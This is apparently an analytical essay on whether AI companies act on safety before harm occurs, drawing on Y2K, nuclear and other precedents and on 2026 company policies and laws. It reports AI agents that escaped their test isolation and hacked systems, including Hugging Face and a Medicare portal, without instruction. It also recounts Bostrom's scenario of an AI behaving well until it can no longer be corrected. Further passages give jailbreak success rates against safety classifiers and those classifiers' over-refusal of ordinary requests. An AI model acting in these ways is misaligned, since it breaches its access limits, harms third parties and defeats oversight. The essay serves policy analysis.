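Disasters produce inquiries, lawsuits and books, but preventing one may leave few records. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) points out that an accident proves something was wrong, but a lack of accidents does not prove that nothing was. The historical record therefore probably understates how often industries act early. The historian Zachary Loeb told KSJD in *Y2K looking back on the bug that wasn't* (2024) that when people do what a crisis requires, others often remember the crisis as a joke.

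Writers also tend to pick cases that suit their views. Kroll and colleagues, who want AI companies to adopt established safety methods, mostly discuss disasters in which organisations ignored known hazards. The forum post *Y2K* instead offers a success story as a model for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Vermeer says he chose his four technologies mainly because influential people were already citing them. His comparison is therefore useful for judging their proposals, but his cases are not a representative sample. Aidinoff and Kaiser complain that commentators too often rely on a single episode, usually the Manhattan Project or Asilomar. They recommend using several cases and studying where each comparison fails.

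### The year 2000 computer repairs

The forum post's success story is the repair of the world's computers before the year 2000 (Y2K). Early programmers had stored only the last two digits of each year to save expensive memory, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s, companies and governments searched their software for such dates, rewrote the affected code and replaced equipment. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, cites estimates that this work cost about $100 billion in the United States and $500 billion worldwide. The worldwide estimate came from a journalist.

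Hundreds of faults still appeared, but none caused serious disruption. Some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies charged customers twice, and an American spy satellite system worked less well for a time.

Countries that had prepared much less for Y2K fared about as well. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and a British advisory group told travellers to avoid the country around the new year. The Senate committee had expected widespread computer failures in China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. Quiggin's *The Y2K scare* (2005) concludes from how little went wrong abroad that most of the money was wasted. He argues that, outside a few critical systems, organisations could have waited and fixed faults as they appeared, as most small businesses did.

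Defenders of the repairs have several answers. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax, here comes a history lesson* argues that software companies sent corrected versions of their products worldwide, which protected people who had done nothing. The Senate committee adds that latecomers learned from the leaders, that multinational companies repaired their foreign sites, and that many organisations had extra staff standing by. Some faults also went unreported. Thirty-two countries told an international monitoring centre that they had no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries.

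If the corrected software did spread this way, Italy is a poor comparison because it also benefited from the repairs. Quiggin replies that officials had justified the expense by the need to check vast numbers of individual devices, and that repairs made elsewhere could not have done this for Italy. He adds that if Italy could rely on American work, Australia could have done so too. But somebody had to do the work first, so this second point is an argument for free-riding and does not show that the repairs were unnecessary.

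The best evidence on the size of the danger concerns embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3 per cent of them to fail, but tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the figure at 0.001 per cent, at least 2,000 times lower. Many of the checks on individual devices were therefore probably unnecessary, but the case for repairing large payment and record systems is stronger.

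The dispute persists partly because nobody carried out a serious evaluation afterwards. According to Computerworld's *Congress* (2000), a House subcommittee decided that federal spending had been justified because private companies had spent heavily too. But companies may also have overspent. Quiggin notes that a manager who advised a full repair could credit it if nothing went wrong, while one who advised waiting would gain little by being right and could be blamed for any failure. Both sides can cite surveys from before the new year, in which over 70 per cent of companies said they had already had date-related faults, almost none of which the public had noticed. The surveys show that the bug was real, but also that companies could often fix it after it struck.

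Even if the Y2K repairs did prevent a disaster, the conditions were unusually favourable. Organisations knew the deadline and the fault, and any that ignored them would suffer much of the loss themselves. Congress also limited companies' liability for what they disclosed in good faith, and eased their worries that sharing information would break competition law. AI companies have no such deadline or agreed description of the fault, but Congress could give them similar legal protection.

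### RAND's four comparisons

Vermeer compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering on features that affect how well governments can control them:

| Technology | Serious safety or security risk | Civil and military uses | Hard for newcomers to develop | Physical parts that governments can control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
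| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering (1970s policies) | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Vermeer then asks what would follow if AI matched each of them. If AI is very dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) might work. If it poses little risk, governments could leave most of the rules to private standards bodies, as they did with the internet. If it is dangerous but cheap to develop, he prefers the approach used in genetic engineering, in which trusted scientific bodies help researchers agree on common rules.

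Encryption is a cautionary example for AI. The American government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export until the late 1990s, but determined foreign users got it anyway, and there is some evidence that American software companies lost sales. Manufacturers also built deliberately weak versions for export. In 2023, researchers were still finding security holes linked to this practice in radios used by emergency services.

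The row of the table that best matches AI may change over time. A system that only a few companies can afford to build today may be cheap to reproduce later, so a policy based on AI's similarity to nuclear technology could stop working. Vermeer's features are also more useful for judging whether a government can enforce a rule than whether companies will act before one exists.

### Nuclear analogies in AI research

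Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, systematically reviewed the most popular comparison, between AI and nuclear technology. She searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that combined AI with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", then followed up their references. She kept 43 works that examined a nuclear case or theory and used it to make recommendations about AI.

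Some of these works draw lessons from the years around the first atomic bomb. Toby Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that AI developers should not leave safety work until just before they build a powerful system, because rivals would learn the key ideas and follow closely, leaving little time for it. A second group borrows ideas about strategy, such as deterring a country from seeking dominance in AI by threatening its computing centres. A third uses institutions like the IAEA as models, or proposes controlling advanced chips as governments control uranium. The most recent group draws on nuclear power regulation, which requires operators to show that risks stay below a set limit.

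Hatz found that researchers often acknowledge the weaknesses of comparing AI to nuclear weapons. AI is software, it changes faster, and private companies lead its development. Inspectors would find it harder to monitor, and governments do not agree about its dangers the way they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima. The history is also limited as evidence because nuclear weapons are a single case, the surviving record may be biased, and nobody can rerun events to see what a different policy would have done.

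She still defends the analogy because it gives researchers a precise vocabulary, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and can show what will not work. For example, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead, and rivals might reject a similar plan for AI. Her defence is convincing when the analogy is used to generate ideas and warnings, but using it to predict what will happen with AI requires the two cases to share causes. Her selection rules also favoured works that found lessons in nuclear history, so the review cannot show whether that history is a better guide than other cases.

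### Testing the match feature by feature

No earlier industry matches AI on every feature that affected the outcomes in other industries.

| Feature | AI | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Number of leading developers | A handful, with many followers | DNA synthesis |
| Speed of change | Major advances within months | Nuclear physics in 1939 |
| Cost of copying | Very low once a system exists | Encryption |
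| Ease of verifying a safeguard | Tests are possible but can miss serious faults | Medicines |
| Who bears the harm | Customers and strangers | Chemicals |
| Small, frequent accidents | Common, but the worst might come without warning | Aviation for small accidents, nuclear power for the worst |

The leading DNA suppliers were few enough to agree on a screening standard, and the leading AI companies could do the same. As with DNA suppliers, smaller firms could stay outside the agreement. But AI companies may have more to gain than DNA suppliers by getting ahead of their competitors. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a technology race is especially dangerous when the competitors are closely matched. Spending on safety can also increase the risk in this model, because it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

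When a technology develops quickly, there is little time to negotiate safety measures. After the discovery of fission, Szilard had only about four months to persuade his colleagues to keep their results secret before German officials held a secret meeting on its military uses. But fast change can also help, because a company can update an AI system on its own servers far more quickly than a chemical manufacturer can rebuild a plant.

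That advantage disappears once other people have a copy of the model. A trained AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, and anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run it. A developer that publishes its weights, or loses them to a thief, cannot recall them to add a safeguard. Hatz notes that this has no direct nuclear parallel. The nuclear comparison fits better before a model exists, because developers need advanced chips from a few suppliers.

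Inspectors could count those chips. Hatz cites work by Mauricio Baker suggesting that, with enough preparation, verifying an AI treaty might be no harder than verifying some nuclear ones. But a chip count measures a company's computing power, not the safety of its product. Testing AI for safety is more like testing medicines, which companies can do without fully understanding how the medicines work. Standard tests on rats might have missed the harm from thalidomide. Similarly, a standard set of questions can miss a fault in an AI system that appears only in use.

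Many of these faults hurt customers, which gives developers a reason to fix them. Other faults hurt people who never chose the product. Kroll and colleagues describe software that used American patients' past medical costs to estimate how ill they were and select some for extra care. Black patients had lower costs than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the software underestimated their needs. Like people living near a chemical plant, those patients were exposed to harm from a product they hadn't chosen. Responsible Care seems to have done more to prevent accidents at work, which cost the companies money, than to reduce pollution. If AI companies respond to the same incentives, they will fix faults that drive away customers sooner than faults that harm other people.

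### Whether small accidents can prepare anyone for a large one

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is not exceptional and that its developers should use the safety methods of older industries. They argue that disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* were foreseeable. People inside the organisations knew of the hazards, but deadlines, incentives and a dislike of bad news kept them from acting, and Kroll and colleagues see the same pressures in AI companies. These cases are good evidence about how organisations fail, but weaker evidence that warnings are reliable, because inquiries after disasters often find a warning and nobody holds inquiries into warnings that no disaster followed.

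The best precedent Kroll and colleagues offer comes from the software industry. Large internet companies practise "site reliability engineering", in which managers decide in advance how much downtime a service may have. If downtime exceeds that limit, the company can delay new features until the service is reliable again. Executives can usually overrule the delay, but they have to justify doing so afterwards. The method suits outages, which are frequent, easy to measure and expensive for the company. Kroll and colleagues accept that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, pressure has to come from outside, for example through regulation.

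Kroll and colleagues say that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others, wrongly treat AI as wholly new. But Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) does not depend on novelty alone. He suggested that a capable system with the wrong goals might behave well until people could no longer correct it, and only then pursue those goals. If so, people could learn little about a large accident from small ones, and a good safety record might be misleading. Kroll and colleagues do not answer this argument directly, because they reject the focus on hypothetical future systems and want attention on present harm.

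Industries can sometimes establish safety practices before an accident occurs. Nuclear engineers designed containment buildings before any commercial reactor had a serious accident. Kroll and colleagues recommend STAMP, a method in which engineers first list the losses they want to avoid. The engineers then map which people and components control each part of the system, look for conditions that could lead to a loss, and redesign the system to remove those conditions.

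STAMP requires engineers to understand how the parts of a system might behave. Kroll and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the method needs changing for AI, whose behaviour often comes from training examples instead of written instructions. If engineers can predict that behaviour well enough, they can look for a catastrophic failure before it happens. Otherwise, the containment building is the more useful precedent, because it can limit the damage even when operators do not understand what is going wrong, as at Three Mile Island.

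## What AI companies have done before harm, alone and together

AI companies have adopted many safety measures that no law required, but they adopted a good number of them after something had gone wrong. Only measures against harms that have not yet occurred can show whether these companies act before harm.

### Harms that have occurred and harms that have not

AI-assisted hacking has already hurt people. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few.

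AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, have also broken into computer systems without anyone asking them to. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it.

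OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models (EconoTimes (2026), in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*). Anthropic's agents had also acted on the internet without permission during tests. By early September the company had paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). These pauses were voluntary and probably expensive, but both companies acted after harm had occurred.

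Some measures are harder to classify as coming before or after harm. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for tightening the company's safeguards. One was the Hugging Face break-in, and the other was early evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached it (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). The company was responding to one kind of attack and trying to prevent a much larger kind that had not happened.

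By December 2026 there was no known case of anyone using AI to start a pandemic. No AI system had built its own successors without human involvement either, a step that some researchers fear would put AI beyond human control. Measures against these two dangers are therefore the better test of whether AI companies can act before harm occurs.

### Filters against biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models, mainly to stop people from using it to make biological or chemical weapons. Under its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates to September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026), the company strengthens its safeguards as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need the stricter protections, though it had not established this.

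Part of the evidence came from a small trial in which people wrote plans for obtaining a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored about 25 per cent on average, while those who could also use Opus 4 scored about 63 per cent. The later laboratory trial with 153 beginners suggests that a better written plan is still far from a weapon. Anthropic may therefore have switched on its protections before they were needed, as a cautious company should expect to do some of the time.

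OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent. It treated the system as highly capable in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a beginner cause severe harm. In David Gee's terms, both companies took precautions under uncertainty.

Anthropic's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of an early version against 10,000 artificial attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. The attempts succeeded 86 per cent of the time on the unprotected model and 4.4 per cent on the protected one. In a public contest in February 2025, one participant still found a single method that defeated the classifiers on every test question.

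The protection raised the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent and caused the model to refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests. A service that receives a million harmless requests a day would refuse about 3,800 more of them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reported that a redesigned version needed only about 1 per cent more computing and refused about 0.05 per cent of ordinary requests.

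If computing were the only added expense, the first version would have had an efficiency of about 81 per cent in Paul Christiano's sense, and the second about 99 per cent. As in the earlier worked example, research made the safeguard cheap enough for a company to adopt alone. But Anthropic had switched on its protections before the cheaper version existed, so a small efficiency gap cannot fully explain its decision. Its published policy had already committed it to act, and breaking that promise would have been embarrassing.

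Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for ways past its filters. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an automated system that could find as many serious weaknesses as all of them combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal in October, nearly three months early. Anthropic judged this itself, by comparing the system with contests it had run between April and September.

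An AI company can also change the rules that trigger its own safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for the development of new biological and chemical weapons among recent changes to its policy. Scientists learn more about the danger over time, so thresholds should sometimes move. The NIH also revised its rules on recombinant DNA, but it was not the one doing the experiments.

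Nobody knows whether the filters have stopped an attack. They protect the public only while would-be attackers can't get a comparable model without filters. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A company that acts alone may therefore mostly gain time, which others could use to improve DNA screening or vaccines.

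### What the companies would do if rivals did less

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each addressed the possibility that competitors will not match their safeguards.

| Company | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In 2023 it promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind | In October 2024 it reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones; in February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause alone |
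| OpenAI | Its 2023 policy had no exception for what rivals did | Since April 2025 it has allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | It published its first framework in May 2024 | In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones |

OpenAI attached conditions to its exception. Before using it, the company would have to confirm that the danger had shifted, announce the change publicly, and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was revising the whole policy in August 2026, so these conditions may change.

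Anthropic's change went further. The February 2026 version of its policy separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Time reported that Anthropic would still consider delaying development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told the magazine that stopping alone would not help anyone if competitors carried on. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026.

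Google DeepMind's reason was that some safeguards do society much less good if only one developer adopts them, which is close to the economists' account of free-riding. This argument is most convincing for dangers that any leading model could create, since an attacker will choose the least protected model. It is a weaker excuse for a company to neglect its own security, because the theft of its model weights does damage whatever other companies have done.

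These clauses weaken the promises, but they may also make them more believable, because a company that promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did might break its word. However, if three companies each wait to see what the others do, all three can end up with weaker safeguards. Whether the clauses cause this depends on how quickly a company invokes them and whether outsiders can check its claim that a rival fell short.

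### Leading by example

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company can get its rivals to improve without any agreement, which he calls the "Race to the Top". For example, when someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few people do this, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Walter Oi made a similar point about safer factories. The recruits add to the firm's private gain in the condition for acting alone, even if customers pay nothing extra.

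In one recent case, a rival did follow. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting independent evaluators with roughly the access employees have. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's rules for the assessments cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication of the results. But OpenAI had just been through the Hugging Face incident, and a White House accord had urged the whole industry to take similar steps, so Anthropic's example may not have prompted the decision.

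The new arrangements address outside auditors' reliance on what companies tell them. Brundage and colleagues divide outside audits into four levels of assurance. At the first, which they considered the best current practice in January 2026, auditors still rely heavily on the company's statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception, but nobody yet knows how to do that. The second level requires more access to private information and less trust in what the company says. Evaluators who work inside a company might reach it, but they still need the company's permission to be there.

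Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, doubts that the strategy makes the world safer. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic speeds up AI development by competing at the frontier, and that the standard it wants others to copy is still far too low. Amodei accepts part of this, writing that the strategy works best for the leading company and that leading also accelerates the field. Whether the strategy does more good than harm depends on how much safety rivals copy relative to how much Anthropic speeds up progress, and nobody has measured either.

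### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted time to better secure its weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted to be stricter with itself about safety. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in full in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

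This counts as acting alone and before harm. But it followed the summer's unauthorised actions by AI agents, which had shown how a model could escape a company's control, so it resembles a response to a near miss more than to a theoretical risk.

At the same time, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, to let its safeguards catch up (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also began testing a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. The wait is meant to keep a new model from starting work on its successor at once and to give people time to study it first, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report.

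The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used a computer model to estimate how long the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median of only two or three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks.

The figure is so small mainly because Anthropic delayed a training run without stopping its research. Its staff can spend the six weeks testing better methods on smaller models, with help from the AI systems they already have. Training of the next model then starts late but benefits from what they have learned. This research matters because, according to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in what models can do. Lifland thinks the forecast is slightly too low.

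The same forecasters expect waiting periods to have a larger effect, because these apply to each new model and interrupt the use of AI to improve AI.

| Measure | Estimated delay to full automation of AI research | Estimated delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

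Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to look further ahead, to AI much more capable than people. They estimated that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and both estimated delays are much shorter than that. All these figures depend on one model of how AI speeds up its own development, a process nobody has yet observed from start to finish. Lifland gives them very wide ranges.

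Amodei's essay contains the best reply to the forecasters' estimate, although he wrote it before they published. He calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that is three months ahead would give up half its lead. He is measuring how much of its lead Anthropic would lose, while the forecasters are measuring how much later the danger would arrive. Both can be right, in which case a company that delays alone can lose much of its lead and postpone the danger very little.

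The forecast also doesn't account for what Anthropic does with the six weeks. If the company uses them to stop a theft of its model weights, the delay will be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same day as they would have without it.

Outsiders cannot easily check how much Anthropic gave up by delaying training. In the discussion under StanislavKrym's post, one reader wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have used its computers for something else anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in a stock market listing on 19 November (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), so it could afford a delay more easily than a firm short of money, although it now also has shareholders to answer to.

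A third reader, Roger Dearnaley, defended Anthropic's refusal to stop altogether. Suppose its leaders think AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if they develop it quickly, and a 60 per cent chance if a less careful company does. Stopping alone would then seem to make a good outcome less likely. The reasoning is valid, but it depends on the company's belief that it is more careful than its competitors. If every leading company believes this about itself, they will all keep going for the same reason.

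### Promises made together

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, for example, to test their systems before release, protect their models' weights and share information about risks. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The government organised the commitments while it was considering regulation, so they are not evidence of what companies would agree to on their own.

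At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed a second set of commitments, and the number later rose to twenty. The signers included Zhipu, a Chinese developer. They agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, to publish their plans for staying below it, and not to develop or release any model whose risk they could not keep below it.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities. A similar agreement among nuclear plant operators might have spread the lesson of the Davis-Besse incident before the Three Mile Island accident. But the forum does not inspect and grade companies the way the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations does, and no regulator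 is prepared to act on its findings.

The most recent joint promise is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The signers promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, as The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). AI agents had already caused incidents at two of the signers by then, so the promise to share alerts came after harm.

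Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that the companies' plans concentrate on preventing a disaster and do little to prepare a joint response if prevention fails. He attributes this to free-riding and recommends standing arrangements like those for nuclear accidents and pandemics, with procedures that everyone has agreed in advance. These would be easier to negotiate than a limit on development, because preparing for an emergency does not slow anyone down.

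### How well companies kept the promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signers by breaking the eight commitments into specific actions and checking what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

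A low score may reflect secrecy more than neglect, since a company could guard its weights well but publish nothing about it, partly to avoid helping thieves. A high score doesn't guarantee safety either. Within a year of the study, agents belonging to the top-scoring company had broken into Hugging Face.

Companies acted on the Seoul promises more by publishing documents than by setting limits. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that twelve companies had published safety plans, and scored the plans against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, such as whether a company had a method for finding unknown risks. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve plans would have scored 52 per cent, so companies could improve substantially without new ideas.

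Most of the companies had not put a number on the risk they would accept or specified which capabilities would make them pause. Without those details, it is hard to tell whether a company has broken the central promise it made in Seoul. The criteria come from older industries, and meeting some of them may require more precision than anyone can yet achieve with AI. That would help explain why companies gave no number for acceptable risk, but it is a weaker explanation for why they set no rule about when to stop.

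Neither study had a comparison group, so neither can show whether the commitments changed anything. The studies do show that companies keep vague and public-facing promises more visibly than expensive or secret ones. This pattern resembles the one critics describe in Responsible Care.

### The search for a common limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit based on perplexity that several companies could adopt. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, and lower scores mean better predictions. Developers would commit to staying above a certain score until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores since GPT-3.5, and Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's.

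Companies rarely share such figures, so this was a real step towards checking one another's progress. It also shows why coordination is difficult. Pachocki acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between companies and that the measure misses progress made after pretraining. Kaplan raises the second problem too, because models learn to write code and solve scientific problems through reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

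Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could also cheat by building an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z". Such a model would presumably score badly on ordinary text and so stay within the limit. They still think the proposal would be better than nothing, and that perplexity could be one part of a stronger system.

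On the day Amodei announced the delay, OpenAI called for shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. It argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI did not say where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass it. Rivals are most likely to disagree on these terms, because any threshold would stop some of them sooner than others.

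As Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt the limits individually. That may reduce the risk under competition law, but it also removes the means of enforcement, because the companies would have no agreement with each other to breach.

### Where the law has replaced promises

The European Union has gone furthest in making voluntary measures compulsory. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their sale and fining companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026).

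California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents to the state. A company still decides most of what its framework contains, so the law makes a voluntary policy enforceable without making it stricter. This could discourage companies from making detailed promises, as fear of the courts did at some Canadian chemical companies. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027.

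California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Legislators chose computing power because it is easy to count, but better algorithms are making it a less reliable indicator of danger. The European threshold for presuming serious risk is ten times lower, so it covers more models.

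A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary system for giving the US government early access to new models. That month, the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result works like compulsory licensing. Companies have more reason to cooperate with a voluntary system when the government has shown it can take their products off the market.

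Amodei wants Congress to pass a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also impose waiting periods of 60 to 90 days and let the government block models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities. It would bind the AI industry itself, unlike the letter on DNA screening that AI leaders signed. Amodei also thinks states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued.

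A company that supports regulation may not want the same rules as safety campaigners. In October 2026 someone leaked a bill that Anthropic had drafted. Safety campaigners objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Some online commenters quoted by InfoQ suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI want the federal government to protect them from competition with Google, Chinese developers and free models. They offer no evidence, but large DNA suppliers face much the same suspicion.

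### Which conditions the record meets

The first condition for acting alone is that a developer can foresee the harm. AI companies largely meet this condition for biological weapons, where they can describe the danger and test for parts of it, though they cannot say how likely an attack is. They were worse at foreseeing harm from their own agents. After the July break-in, OpenAI concluded that isolated computing environments alone could not contain its most capable models.

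The second condition, that a safeguard costs less if the developer adds it early, holds only for some measures. A company loses little by waiting for evidence before it adds a filter to a model on its own servers. Security for model weights has to be in place before such evidence appears, yet it is the commitment on which companies could show the least progress in 2025.

The companies have mostly adopted cheap measures before harm and expensive ones after it. The filters now add about 1 per cent to the computing bill. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent, according to Constantin. OpenAI introduced that monitoring and paused training after the Hugging Face break-in. The main exceptions are Anthropic's first filters and its six-week delay. Anthropic recruits staff and wins attention partly through its reputation for safety, so it probably gains more from caution than its rivals do.

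The conditions for coordination are harder to meet:

| Condition | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| Few firms, or one large enough to impose a standard | Partly. A handful of companies lead, but none can set terms for the rest |
| A small efficiency gap | Yes for filters, no for slowing development |
| Cheap checks on compliance | Not yet. Outsiders depend on access that companies grant |
| Outsiders cannot take much business | No. Google and Meta stayed out of the Paris Call, and Chinese rivals are close behind |
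| Firms or their customers bear much of the harm | Partly. Incidents damage reputations, but a pandemic would mostly hurt strangers |

The joint measures so far fit this pattern. Companies have agreed to share information and publish plans, which requires little of them and takes no business away from anyone. They have not agreed on a specific point at which they would all stop, even though they promised in Seoul to define one.

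Those who don't join are the most serious obstacle to a joint slowdown. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so even perfect cooperation among American companies would not be enough without an international agreement. Amodei puts more weight on what American companies and their government can do within that lead. If he is right, a few companies and one government could be enough.
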